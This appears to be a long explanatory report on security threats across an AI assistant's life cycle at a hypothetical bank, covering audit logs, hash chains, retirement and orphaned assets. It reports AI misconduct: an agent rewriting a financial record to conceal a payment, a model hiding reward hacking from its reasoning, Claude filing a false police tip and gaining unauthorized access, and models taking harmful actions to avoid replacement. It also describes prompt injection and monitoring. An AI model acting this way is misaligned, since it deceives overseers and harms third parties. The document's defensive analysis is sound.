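| Re-evaluation | I?: automatic replies to impostors | D: planted letters; E?: altered quality measurements | I?: change with no record of who approved it | I?: new tool that can read customer accounts | E?: invented complaints get a good model withdrawn | I?: permission to send letters; I?: old checkpoint restored without new tests |

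## Repudiation and missing audit logs

Every entry in the repudiation column of the bank's grid has a question mark because it depends on what the bank decided to record. Suppose a customer has a letter from the bank that promises six months to appeal. The bank asks Priya, who handled the complaint, why she approved the letter, and she says she never saw that draft. Without a reliable audit log, the bank may be unable to prove whether she did.

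### What counts as repudiation

Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. It involves an action, a person who could deny it, and a third party, such as a court or ombudsman, whom the evidence would have to convince. Priya may be sincere, since a handler who approves dozens of letters a day will forget most of them.

Some related problems remain even when nobody disputes who did what:

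- **Poor traceability:** the bank can prove that Priya approved the letter, but cannot find the training letter that taught the model the wrong time limit.
- **Poor explainability:** the engineers have found the training letter, but cannot explain why the model followed it instead of thousands of correct replies.
- **Ignorance:** the log contains the answer, but nobody has looked.

Better records would help with the first problem but do little for the second, and they might make the third worse by giving people more to read.

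*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) draws similar distinctions for research. An experiment is reproducible if someone else can rerun it, and replicable if the rerun gives the same result. Provenance is where the data and code came from. Non-repudiation means that the reported result came from a particular run that the author cannot later misrepresent. At the bank, engineers could run the customer's complaint through the same model again and get the same six-month promise. That would show that the assistant could have written the letter, but not that Priya approved it.

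### How a missing log enables denial

The argument that a missing log leads to repudiation has five premises:

1. Somebody takes an action that may matter later, such as approving a letter.
2. That person may deny it, out of dishonesty or poor memory.
3. Whoever settles the dispute needs evidence that links the action to the person.
4. Only the audit log could contain that evidence.
5. The log has no entry for the action, or has one that nobody can rely on.

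If all five are true, the denial succeeds. The fourth is the easiest to challenge, because the bank also has copies of its outgoing mail and records of who was logged in that morning. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on AI agents that partly recovered information about responsibility even when the usual logs were missing. A missing log therefore makes a successful denial possible, but how likely it is depends on the strength of the other evidence. An assistant probably weakens that evidence. Colleagues might have recognized a letter that Priya wrote herself, but the model's drafts sound much the same whoever requests them.

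The fifth premise can be true even if the bank has an enormous log, because a log must be complete, intact, attributable and truthful to settle a dispute. Nian and colleagues have slightly different requirements: an auditor must be able to recover each action and its context, check it against policy, identify who was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the record. They don't list truthfulness separately. Their integrity scale measures protection against later changes, so a false entry that a program signs immediately could get the top score.

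### Complete: Copilot's missing file names

In July 2025 Zack Korman, an executive at the security company Pistachio, found a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log normally showed which file it had opened. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the log left this out. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* gives the example of an employee who reads confidential files before leaving to start a competitor. The employee could deny opening them, and the log would contain no record of the files to disprove it.

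The accounts differ on what the log still contained. Pistachio calls it empty, heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the event was logged without the file's name. If either of the last two is right, an auditor who only counted events would have noticed nothing wrong.

Korman found the gap by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, so ordinary users had probably triggered it too. According to Pistachio, another researcher had disclosed it a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17, but told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros later repeated the request and found the file names in the log. The fix helps with new entries, but a company investigating an employee who left that spring may still have an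 unnoticed gap in its records.

Logs of AI agents often have similar gaps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replayed agents' logs through a program that checks whether events happened in a permitted order. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could only flag risky types of action. Similarly, if the bank's log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to check that a handler approved each letter before it went out.

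A supplier's documentation is also weak evidence that a log is complete. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log some changes to agents that Microsoft had documented as logged. The bank's engineers should perform each important action and then look for it in the log.

### Intact: a payment that disappeared

A complete record is of little use if someone can edit it without being noticed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked as an agent on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. A file of the company's assets listed a $35,000 transfer to his personal account. He called the entry outdated and asked the agent to clean up the file. The agent replaced the entry with one for a general reserve and kept the format unchanged. It later refused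 to rewrite the board's minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment.

Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so the simulation does not show how often agents do this. The file was also a business record rather than an audit log, but a log in an ordinary file or database table has the same weakness, because an edited copy can look as tidy as the original.

Attackers can also target the programs that store logs. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE and other methods to a security monitoring product and lists tampered logs among the threats to the product's central component. Nian and colleagues surveyed approaches for AI agents and found that only two protected records cryptographically or made tampering evident.

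Audit logs can be ranked by four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change entries without detection. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log links the entries so that a change to one affects everything after it. A signed log also lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

### A hash chain over five records

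In a hash chain, a program computes each record's hash from the record itself and the previous hash:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*).

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A simpler function can show how the chain works. Each record has a number, and we compute its hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the record's number, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. The chain starts from *h*(0) = 0.

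| *i* | Record | Number | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after a change to record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya requests a draft | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | The assistant writes it | 45 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | Priya approves it | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| 4 | The mail program sends it | 8 | 75 | 82 |
| 5 | An engineer edits the system prompt | 61 | 81 | 29 |

For record 3, for example, 7 × 28 + 30 = 226, which leaves a remainder of 24. Suppose an intruder replaces Priya's name in record 3 with another handler's, which changes the record's number from 30 to 31. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets 25 instead of the stored 24 and knows something has changed. If the intruder also changes the stored hash to 25, record 3 passes, but record 4 now gives 82 instead of 75, so the intruder has to replace every later hash as well.

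Someone with full control of the log can do this and produce a consistent chain that ends in 29. The auditor can detect the forgery only by knowing that the original ended in 81.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the intruder deletes records 4 and 5, the remaining hashes (12, 28 and 24) are still correct, because no hash depends on later records. The auditor sees a valid log that shows Priya approving the letter but nobody sending it.

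The bank can detect both attacks if it regularly sends the latest hash and the number of records to someone the log's operators don't control, such as its external auditor. If it sends them every hour, an intruder could still remove up to an hour of recent records undetected. The chain also can't reveal events that the program never recorded.

Tamper-evident logging is older than today's language models. *Janus* (2026), which covers records for AI agents, cites a 2009 paper on it. The same method can protect records of a model's history as well as its daily use. *AI Identity* (2026) describes AuditableLLM, a system that adds an entry to a hash chain whenever someone fine-tunes a model or makes it unlearn data. For the bank, that would mean about 36 retraining entries over three years.

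A signature helps only if the right person holds the key. Keita and Homan argue that researchers should not hold the key that signs their own results, because they could then sign anything. Similarly, in a dispute between the bank and a customer, a signed log proves little to the ombudsman if the bank's own engineers can rewrite it and sign it again.

In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too short a delay for a handler waiting for a draft to notice.

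### Attributable: one account for every handler

Suppose the assistant uses the same service account to read the letter archive for every handler. A customer complains that somebody at the bank has been gossiping about her letter. The log shows that this account opened the letter at 10:14, when 40 handlers were logged in. The entry is complete and unaltered, but any of the 40 can deny having made the request.

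Recording only the handler's name would create a different error by making it look as if the handler had opened the archive directly. Microsoft's log avoids this by recording such access as an interaction with Copilot, separate from a user's own access to a file. Korman thinks that is the right design. The bank's entry should likewise identify both the handler who asked and the program that opened the letter, with a number that links the two.

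The link matters more when several agents share the work. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses third-party software to request sensitive data. If the log records only the second agent's request, an investigator can't tell where the task came from.

### Truthful: reasoning that left out the shortcut

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording this reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved documents. A finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows a weakness in using it as evidence of what a model did.

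*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's results from a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized a model for writing about reward hacking in its reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

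In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. It is one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. But even a perfectly preserved copy of that model's reasoning would have omitted more than a third of its shortcuts.

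*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes recording what an agent actually executed instead of relying on its own account. A separate program between the model and its tools signs a receipt for each action. At the bank, the retrieval program should record which documents it fetched, and the mail program which letter it sent. Engineers can keep the model's reasoning as a clue to why it acted, but they should not use it as proof of what happened.

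### Who repudiates when an agent acts for a user

An agent can produce a false account of its actions, but the people and companies who might have to compensate someone are the ones with a reason to deny things. Suppose a customer's AI agent logs in to the bank's website and accepts a small settlement. The customer denies telling the agent to accept, and the company that runs the agent denies that the agent exceeded its instructions. The bank can prove only that somebody used the right password.

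To settle the dispute, an ombudsman would need records of what the customer authorized and until when, the customer's actual instruction, the agent's request, and the bank's response. No single party has all of these. *AI Identity* points out that when one organization's agent hands work to another's, both organizations' logs must agree on what the first agent delegated. When several agents work together, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their records consistent.

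*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends signing every action with a key that belongs to one agent, and storing the signed records so that nobody can alter them. It argues that this would guarantee that no actor can repudiate an action. That claim is too strong, because a signature shows only that someone or something used the key. The signature would be just as valid if a thief had copied the key, or if a hidden instruction on a web page had caused the agent to accept the settlement. *AI Identity*, by contrast, acknowledges that an audit trail cannot show whether the intention behind an action was legitimate.

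Prompt injection complicates the question further, because the instruction came from neither the customer nor the company. An investigator can see this only if the log includes the text that the agent read, and must still find the right passage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases on a benchmark of failures by groups of agents. Those methods had logs, so better logging alone would not solve the problem.

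### A transcript that nobody checked in time

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip described the sender's memory of seeing someone near the scene, and the optional name and contact fields were blank.

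Neither of the two records of this event led to prompt action. The police website had stored the tip but marked it as spam. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police found it only after Anthropic contacted them on October 7. Anthropic had a transcript of the run but did not discover the tip until September 28, 72 days after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable.

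The transcript prevented repudiation. Without it, the police would have had an anonymous tip that anyone could have written, and Anthropic could not have established that its model was responsible. The transcript also gave Anthropic a basis for judging that Claude was probably producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. But even a log that perfectly identifies the actor gives no warning until a person or program examines it.

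A review of past transcripts had already found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30. That review covered cybersecurity tests, while the false tip came from a different kind of task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that search transcripts and a classifier that blocks some dangerous actions before they run. Search Engine Journal reports that, in tests, Anthropic's newer safeguards blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about how the safeguards would handle kinds of misbehavior that nobody has found yet.

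The bank could start by having a reviewer read 50 random drafts a week. If one draft in 100 gives the wrong time limit, the reviewer has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and about an 87% chance within four weeks, assuming they always recognize the mistake. A program that compares the time limits in every draft with the policy could find the error the same day.

### What to record at each stage

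The bank needs different records at different stages, and most of them concern people's decisions more than the model's output.

| Stage | What to record | What someone could deny without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Who approved the supplier, the use of customers' letters for training, and the plan for logs | A manager denies having agreed to train on letters from the public |
| Development | The source and hash of the weights; which letters went into each training set; who ran each training job | An engineer denies having added or removed a letter |
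| Validation | Every test run, including failures; the versions tested; who graded the drafts and who approved the release | A tester denies that an earlier run failed |
| Deployment | Who released which version, with which system prompt and permissions | An engineer denies having given the assistant access to other customers' replies |
| Monitoring | Each prompt, the documents retrieved, the draft, the handler's edits, the approval and the letter sent, with times and accounts | A handler denies having approved a letter |
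| Re-evaluation | The measurements that reviewers saw, the changes they considered, and who decided | A manager denies having allowed the assistant to send letters |
| Retirement | Who closed each account, and who deleted, kept or transferred each copy | An owner denies having kept a copy of the weights |

The monitoring row should include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, rewrites it after a policy check stops it, and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the check.

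### Duties to log

ETSI EN 304 223 divides logging duties between developers and operators, and the bank is both. Developers must keep an audit trail that covers the operation and management of models, data sets and prompts. Operators must log the actions of both the system and its users, to support security compliance, investigations and repairs. The standard only recommends that operators analyze those logs, so an organization could meet the logging requirement without reading them. Its logging provisions also neither require nor recommend hash chains or any other way to make tampering evident.

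The EU AI Act's logging requirements apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after its release. Proving who did what is not among the stated purposes. The article requires only certain remote biometric identification systems to log who verified their results.

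Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to monitor its operation and to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The bank's assistant drafts replies to complaints, which the Act does not list as a high-risk use. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is listed, so these requirements would apply if the bank began using the assistant to decide who gets a loan.

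The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. An organization with a high-risk system has to check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems. It describes common logging capabilities and requirements, and a shared structure for the information, for use alongside an organization's risk management. A shared structure would help in the settlement dispute, where an ombudsman has to match the agent company's records with the bank's.

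### Whether repudiation belongs to validation

AWS assigns repudiation to validation, and Keita and Homan justify that choice better than AWS does. A researcher can run an experiment many times and report only the best result, and ordinary experiment logs do not prevent this because the researcher controls them. An engineer at the bank could likewise test the assistant six times, show the managers the one run that passed, and deny running the others. Keita and Homan propose that an independent service register every run when it ends, including those that fail. They acknowledge that this would miss runs made entirely outside the service.

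Validation is also a good time to find gaps in the logs for later stages. Korman found Copilot's missing file names by chance, but the bank's testers could look for such gaps deliberately. They could ask two handlers to approve some drafts, then give the log to a colleague who was not present. If the colleague cannot work out who approved which draft, the log is not ready. The testers should repeat the test after each software update.

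But a dispute over test results is only one kind of repudiation. In Priya's case, the weakness enters when managers leave approvals out of the plan for logs or when engineers set up the live service without them. Priya can take advantage of it only once she is approving real letters, and the customer may not complain until the bank has replaced the assistant. In the grid, the threat spans most of the life cycle:

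| Threat | Inception | Development | Validation | Deployment | Monitoring | Re-evaluation | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repudiation: log without handlers' approvals | I? | | D? | I | E, H | D?, I? | H? |

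## What retirement is and what it leaves running

After three years, the bank moves its complaint handlers to a new assistant. An engineer removes the old one from their menus, but most of the system remains. The training job is still scheduled to run every month, its account still has permission to read customers' letters, and the model store still holds about 36 checkpoints.

### Seven events that people call retirement

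Companies apply the word "retirement" to several different events.

| Event | What the owner does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | Announces that use will end, usually with a date | The whole system, still in use |
| End of security support | Stops fixing security flaws | A working system with no new patches |
| Withdrawal of service | Stops accepting ordinary users' requests | Weights, data, accounts, and sometimes access for a few customers |
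| Archiving | Stores parts for possible later use | The stored parts and the old software they need |
| Transfer | Hands parts to another owner | The new owner's copy, and any that the old owner kept |
| Public release | Lets anyone download the weights | Copies that nobody can recall |
| Deletion | Erases a part | Backups and forgotten copies |

The events that make up retirement can happen separately. The publisher of the bank's open-weight model could stop fixing it in the second year while the handlers keep using the assistant. The bank could withdraw the service in the third year and delete nothing until the tenth. Some official guidance treats these events as a single step. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* has three stages (discover, operate and retire), and the only activity it lists under "retire" is decommissioning.

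### What developers do with old models

OpenAI sorts its models into three states: active, deprecated and shutdown. Customers can use an active model with no known end date and a deprecated model until an announced date. A shutdown model no longer accepts requests through the standard service. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months' for specialized variants, but it may give only two weeks' for previews. GPT-5 got six months' notice, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. GPT-4.1 is getting three months', from October 14, 2026, to January 14, 2027.

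Some developers can arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI's policy covers only access, so a customer can't infer from that date whether the company has deleted the weights or kept them.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still retires models, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number.

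Anthropic keeps the weights for reasons beyond research and users' attachment to old models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models facing replacement took harmful actions when they had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that a less final retirement will make such behavior less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

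Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still use the model and that developers can request access. In life cycle terms, Opus 3 is still mostly in the monitoring stage. Because it has users and a working service, it needs the same security attention as a current model.

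Keeping weights creates a security risk. *On model weight preservation* considers a model so capable at something like making biological weapons that Anthropic has to shut it down quickly. Keeping its weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. The essay concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that situation. Few models would justify this, but Anthropic has to guard the weights of all the others indefinitely, and their number grows with every release.

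Other companies publish old models. xAI, for example, released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after it had moved on to newer models. The retirement date can also differ between customers. According to one version of Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft closes an old version to new customers after 12 months and to existing customers six months later.

### OpenEoX: end dates that software can read

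A company that depends on hundreds of products can't easily keep up with hundreds of retirement notices. OpenEoX is a planned format for publishing the dates so that software can read them. A committee at OASIS Open, a standards organization, is developing it. OASIS Open's *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (2025) lists Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat among the contributors. Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, give its four milestones:

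- **General availability:** the vendor first releases the product.
- **End of sales:** the vendor stops selling it.
- **End of security support:** the vendor stops providing security patches.
- **End of life:** the vendor stops all support and maintenance.

Separating security support from other support is useful because a vendor may still answer questions about a product after it has stopped fixing security flaws. A customer who tracked only the end-of-life date could then run unpatched software without knowing it.

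CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommended OpenEoX in February 2026. *CISA Urges OpenEoX Adoption for EOS Device Tracking* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency wants vendors to publish their dates without customer portals or paywalls. CISA had recently ordered federal civilian agencies to list and replace unsupported edge devices, the equipment that connects a network to the outside, because foreign governments' hackers were using them to break into networks. Smith calls OpenEoX an international standard, but two months later Harband and Roguski, one of whom sits on the OASIS committee, described it as still in development.

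Descriptions of OpenEoX's scope also vary. The committee's charter at OASIS Open covers commercial and open source software and hardware. SecurityWeek reports the same initial focus, though the white paper suggests that the fields could apply to AI models. *The End Is Just the Beginning of Better Security* (Murphy, 2026), the description of a CISA analyst's conference talk, includes AI models in what OpenEoX covers.

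The format fits models imperfectly. When a program has a flaw, the vendor replaces the faulty code and the customer installs the patch. If the publisher of the bank's model found a backdoor in the weights, it would probably have to release new ones, and the bank would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. The four dates also don't show whether the vendor has deleted, sold or kept a model. OpenEoX would help the bank most with the ordinary software around the model, such as the library that loads it.

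### What the bank still has

A retained artifact is anything that survives retirement. Suppose the bank also rents cloud storage, where a nightly job backs up new letters. The bank would have a long list of retained artifacts on the Monday after retirement.

| Retained artifact | Its state on Monday |
|---|---|
| Weights | The publisher's original model and about 36 checkpoints |
| Letters | The archive, the training sets and the test sets |
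| Retrieval index | Policies and past replies, which the indexing job still updates |
| Prompt log | Three years of prompts and drafts, but the log viewer is off |
| Backups | Copies of the stores above, plus the letters in cloud storage |
| Scheduled jobs | Intake, indexing, training and backup, all still running |
| Service identities | One for each job, with passwords that still work |
| Endpoint | The assistant's network address, which still answers requests |
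| Names and addresses | The publisher's account name in a setup script; the cloud storage address in the backup job |
| Software | The versions of the libraries that the bank used to load and run the model |

An intruder may be able to recover customers' information from the stored weights and data even if nothing is running. The jobs, accounts, endpoint and addresses pose a different risk because they can send data or accept commands when everyone thinks the system is closed.

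### Jobs and accounts without an owner

A scheduled job keeps running until somebody cancels it or something breaks. Pillar Security's *Discovery of Outdated or Orphaned AI and Agentic Assets* gives the example of an AI agent's task, set up two years ago, that still runs every night under a working service identity although the team that built it has left. The example comes from a security company's list of risks and may be hypothetical, but the bank could easily end up in the same position.

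If nobody cancels the bank's jobs, the indexing job adds new replies to the old index, and the training job saves a 37th checkpoint in the first month and a 48th by the end of the first year. The old assistant's weights would then contain complaints from customers it never drafted a letter for. An engineer who later followed the retirement plan and deleted "all 36 checkpoints" would leave 12 behind.

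Accounts can stay active after their users leave a job. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports figures from Veza, which found 78,000 former employees with active credentials, or 3% of all users in its data. Among the accounts that personnel systems had marked as inactive, 38% still had working permissions in core business applications. Personnel systems record employees' departures but don't track programs, so the accounts of retired programs are presumably harder to catch. Accounts and keys for programs outnumber human users by 17 to one.

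Their number is also rising. In a 2026 survey by the training organization SANS, 76% of organizations reported growth in their use of such accounts, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*.

It is harder to say how often attackers use the orphaned ones. ASIS International reports on a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders in which weak management of these accounts was among the root causes of 40.6% of breaches. That category also includes fixed passwords and keys left in program code, so orphaned accounts alone could explain a much smaller share.

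At the bank, an intruder who found the training job's password in an old script could read new complaints as they arrived. That would be elevation of privilege followed by information disclosure. As with the handlers' shared account, anyone who had known the password could also deny using it.

The bank can reduce this risk by disabling each account for a few weeks before deleting it. If another program still depends on the account, that program will fail while the engineers can easily turn the account back on. They should disable accounts at a quiet time, in case the new assistant is the program that fails.

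### Endpoints that nobody watches

The bank may reasonably leave the old assistant running for a month in case the new one fails. But it may stay on after that if the engineer who was supposed to switch it off has moved to another project. The handlers no longer use the old address, but a computer on the bank's network may still be able to reach it. The reviewers who used to read a sample of the old assistant's drafts now read the new one's, so nobody would be monitoring the old model if an intruder sent it thousands of prompts over a weekend to search for memorized letters.

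Old settings make such an endpoint easier to abuse. TorchServe is a program that runs models built with PyTorch, a machine learning library, and answers requests sent to them. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe*, the program now requires an access token by default and turns off the controls that let callers manage models, to prevent unauthorized calls and keep malicious code out of the server. A service that the bank installed before the change and then forgot could still have the looser defaults.

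An old endpoint is much less worrying if somebody is responsible for it. Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available, and it decides which developers get access. The bank could similarly name an owner and an end date for the old assistant. After that date, a forgotten endpoint is easier to monitor than a live one, because it should receive no requests and the engineers can investigate any that arrive.

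### Model names that strangers can register

At inception, the bank's managers approved an exact account name so that engineers would not download a model from an impostor. That protection can expire, because the publisher may later give up the name.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed how an attacker could exploit this on Hugging Face. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's own name. When an author deletes an account, the account name becomes available to anyone. If another company bought the publisher of the bank's model, the attack could go as follows:

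1. The publisher transfers its models to the buyer's Hugging Face account.
2. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. The bank's setup script still works, so nobody edits it.
3. The publisher deletes its old account.
4. A stranger registers the old account name and uploads a malicious model under the original model name.
5. The stranger's model takes priority over the redirect, and the script downloads it.

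If the publisher had deleted its account without transferring the model, downloads would have failed until the stranger took the name, giving the bank a chance to notice. After a transfer, no step causes a visible failure.

Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On Vertex AI, they found models that Google still listed as verified although the accounts that had published them no longer existed. They registered one of the names and uploaded a model with code that opened a connection to their own servers. Once Vertex AI deployed the model, they had access to the container it ran in, an isolated environment with limited permissions. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the endpoint's permissions. They also found thousands of public code projects that referred to model names anyone could register.

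These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI's customers but not a bank that downloads models directly from Hugging Face.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a model by the code for a specific saved version as well as by name. A stranger's replacement would not contain that version, so the download should fail. They also advise keeping a verified copy in storage that the user controls. The bank already has such a copy, so the assistant was safe from this attack in daily use. The attack could still succeed if somebody rebuilds the assistant years later with the original setup script, perhaps to answer a question from a court. Comparing the download with the hash engineers recorded during development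 would reveal the swap.

Common Lifecycle Enumeration, a format related to OpenEoX, could give an earlier warning. Harband and Roguski describe it as recording single events, such as a change in a component's name or owner. If the buyer published such a record, the bank could update its script before the old name became available.

### Storage addresses that strangers can register

Cloud companies rent out storage in units called buckets. A bucket's name forms part of its web address, and once the owner deletes the bucket, someone else may be able to take the name. In November 2024, the security company watchTowr began looking for abandoned Amazon buckets that had belonged to governments, large companies and major open source projects. *8 Million Requests Later* describes what happened after the company registered about 150 of them for a little over $400.

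In two months, the abandoned buckets received more than eight million requests for files. Some were for software updates, ready-to-run programs and server settings, and came from government, military and bank networks, among others. watchTowr could have answered any of them with a malicious file. It also found that a 2012 security notice on CISA's website still linked to a patch in one of the buckets. CISA removed the link, and AWS took over the buckets so that nobody else could register them.

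watchTowr recorded only who requested what, so it can't tell how many of the eight million requests came from computers that would have run a malicious reply. Some may have come from automated crawlers. It also chose buckets whose names looked interesting. But an attacker would choose the same way, and would need only a few successful replies.

Those requests were attempts to read from an abandoned address. A program that writes to one sends its data to whoever now owns the name. Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk* describes an attacker who deletes an organization's bucket and recreates it under the attacker's own account. The organization's programs then send their data to the new bucket. ITdaily's *Palo Alto Networks warns of ‘bucket hijacking’ in the cloud* explains that the same danger arises when applications still send data to a location that no longer exists.

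At the bank, this could happen because an engineer tried to retire the system properly. Suppose the engineer deletes the old backup bucket to protect customers' letters but forgets the backup job. If a stranger then registers the same bucket name and sets the new bucket to accept the bank's files, the job will send the stranger each day's new complaints. Leaving the old bucket in place would have been safer. The engineer should first cancel the job and watch for a few weeks to see whether anything else uses the address. The bank can then empty the bucket but keep paying for the name, which costs almost nothing.

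### Archived models and unpatched software

The bank may want to keep one checkpoint working so it can investigate later complaints. The software that runs it may no longer get security fixes.

PyTorch's notice for TorchServe, for example, says that people can still download existing versions but that no updates, bug fixes or security patches are planned. A record at ecosyste.ms shows that its code repository was already archived on August 11, 2025. The immediate danger seems modest, since stack.watch's *Pytorch Torchserve* lists two vulnerabilities published in 2023 and none from 2024 into 2026. But researchers may have less reason to examine a program that nobody maintains, and if they find a flaw, its users shouldn't expect a patch.

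A flaw in PyTorch put even users who chose its safer way of loading models at risk. PyTorch has a setting that is supposed to load only a model's weights and ignore any code in the file. Its official documentation treated this setting as safe, but a researcher, Ji'an Zhou, found that a malicious file could still run commands on the computer, as Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* explains. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affects version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it.

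Suppose the bank had archived its first assistant in 2024, with PyTorch 2.5.1 and a note that the safe setting was on. The note was reasonable at the time, but anyone who restores the assistant now would be loading files with a version of PyTorch that has a known critical flaw. Upgrading PyTorch would fix that, but the newer version might not work with the rest of the old software.

The flaw can harm the bank only if the file itself is malicious, so an attacker would first have to alter the archived checkpoint or get an engineer to load a different one. Actual attacks also appear unlikely. Docker Scout's page gives an EPSS score of 0.00225, a statistical estimate that the chance of somebody exploiting the flaw within 30 days is about 0.2%. The bank could lower its risk further by checking the file's hash and loading it on an isolated computer, the same precautions as for a newly downloaded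 model.

### The bank's grid for retirement

AWS's table of controls assigns only information disclosure to retirement, but what the bank leaves behind creates all six kinds of threat. Denial of service is the least obvious, because the bank has stopped using the assistant, but other people may still need its parts. If an engineer deletes an account that the new assistant also uses, the handlers lose their service. The prompt log can become unavailable too, because the bank turned off the log viewer and may have nobody left who knows how to read the files without it. Companies that rent their models can also lose their fine-tuned versions in a forced upgrade. OpenAI, for example, shuts those down on the same schedule as the base model.

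The row also includes harm from earlier stages, including the planted letters and the missing record of Priya's approval. The question marks matter more here than in the rows for earlier stages, because the bank can remove most of these threats by listing everything it still has and giving each item an owner. That list is also the bank's best chance of finding a forgotten account, so the last cell includes a D.

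| Stage | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | E?: stranger registers the publisher's old name | H: planted letters; E?: altered checkpoint in the archive | I?: job account with no owner; H?: log without handlers' approvals | I?, H?: backup job sends letters to a deleted bucket; E?: prompts to an unwatched endpoint; H?: memorized account number | I?, H?: deleted account that the new assistant needs; H?: log that nobody can open | D?, E?: forgotten service identity; E?: unpatched software that loads models |

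## What can be recovered from retired models and their data

Suppose an intruder copies one of the bank's backups two years after the bank retired the old assistant. The backup contains several checkpoints and the retrieval index, but the bank has already deleted the complaint letters. The intruder wants to know what was in the letters and who wrote them.

Residual disclosure is what an attacker can learn about a record or a system's design from retained artifacts, beyond what the attacker would have known without them. For example, if a checkpoint trained on a bank's letters completes "I am writing to complain about" with "the service I received", it reveals nothing, because a model that had never seen the letters would probably write the same. But a real customer's account number in the output almost certainly came from the bank's data.

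### Stored data and trained models

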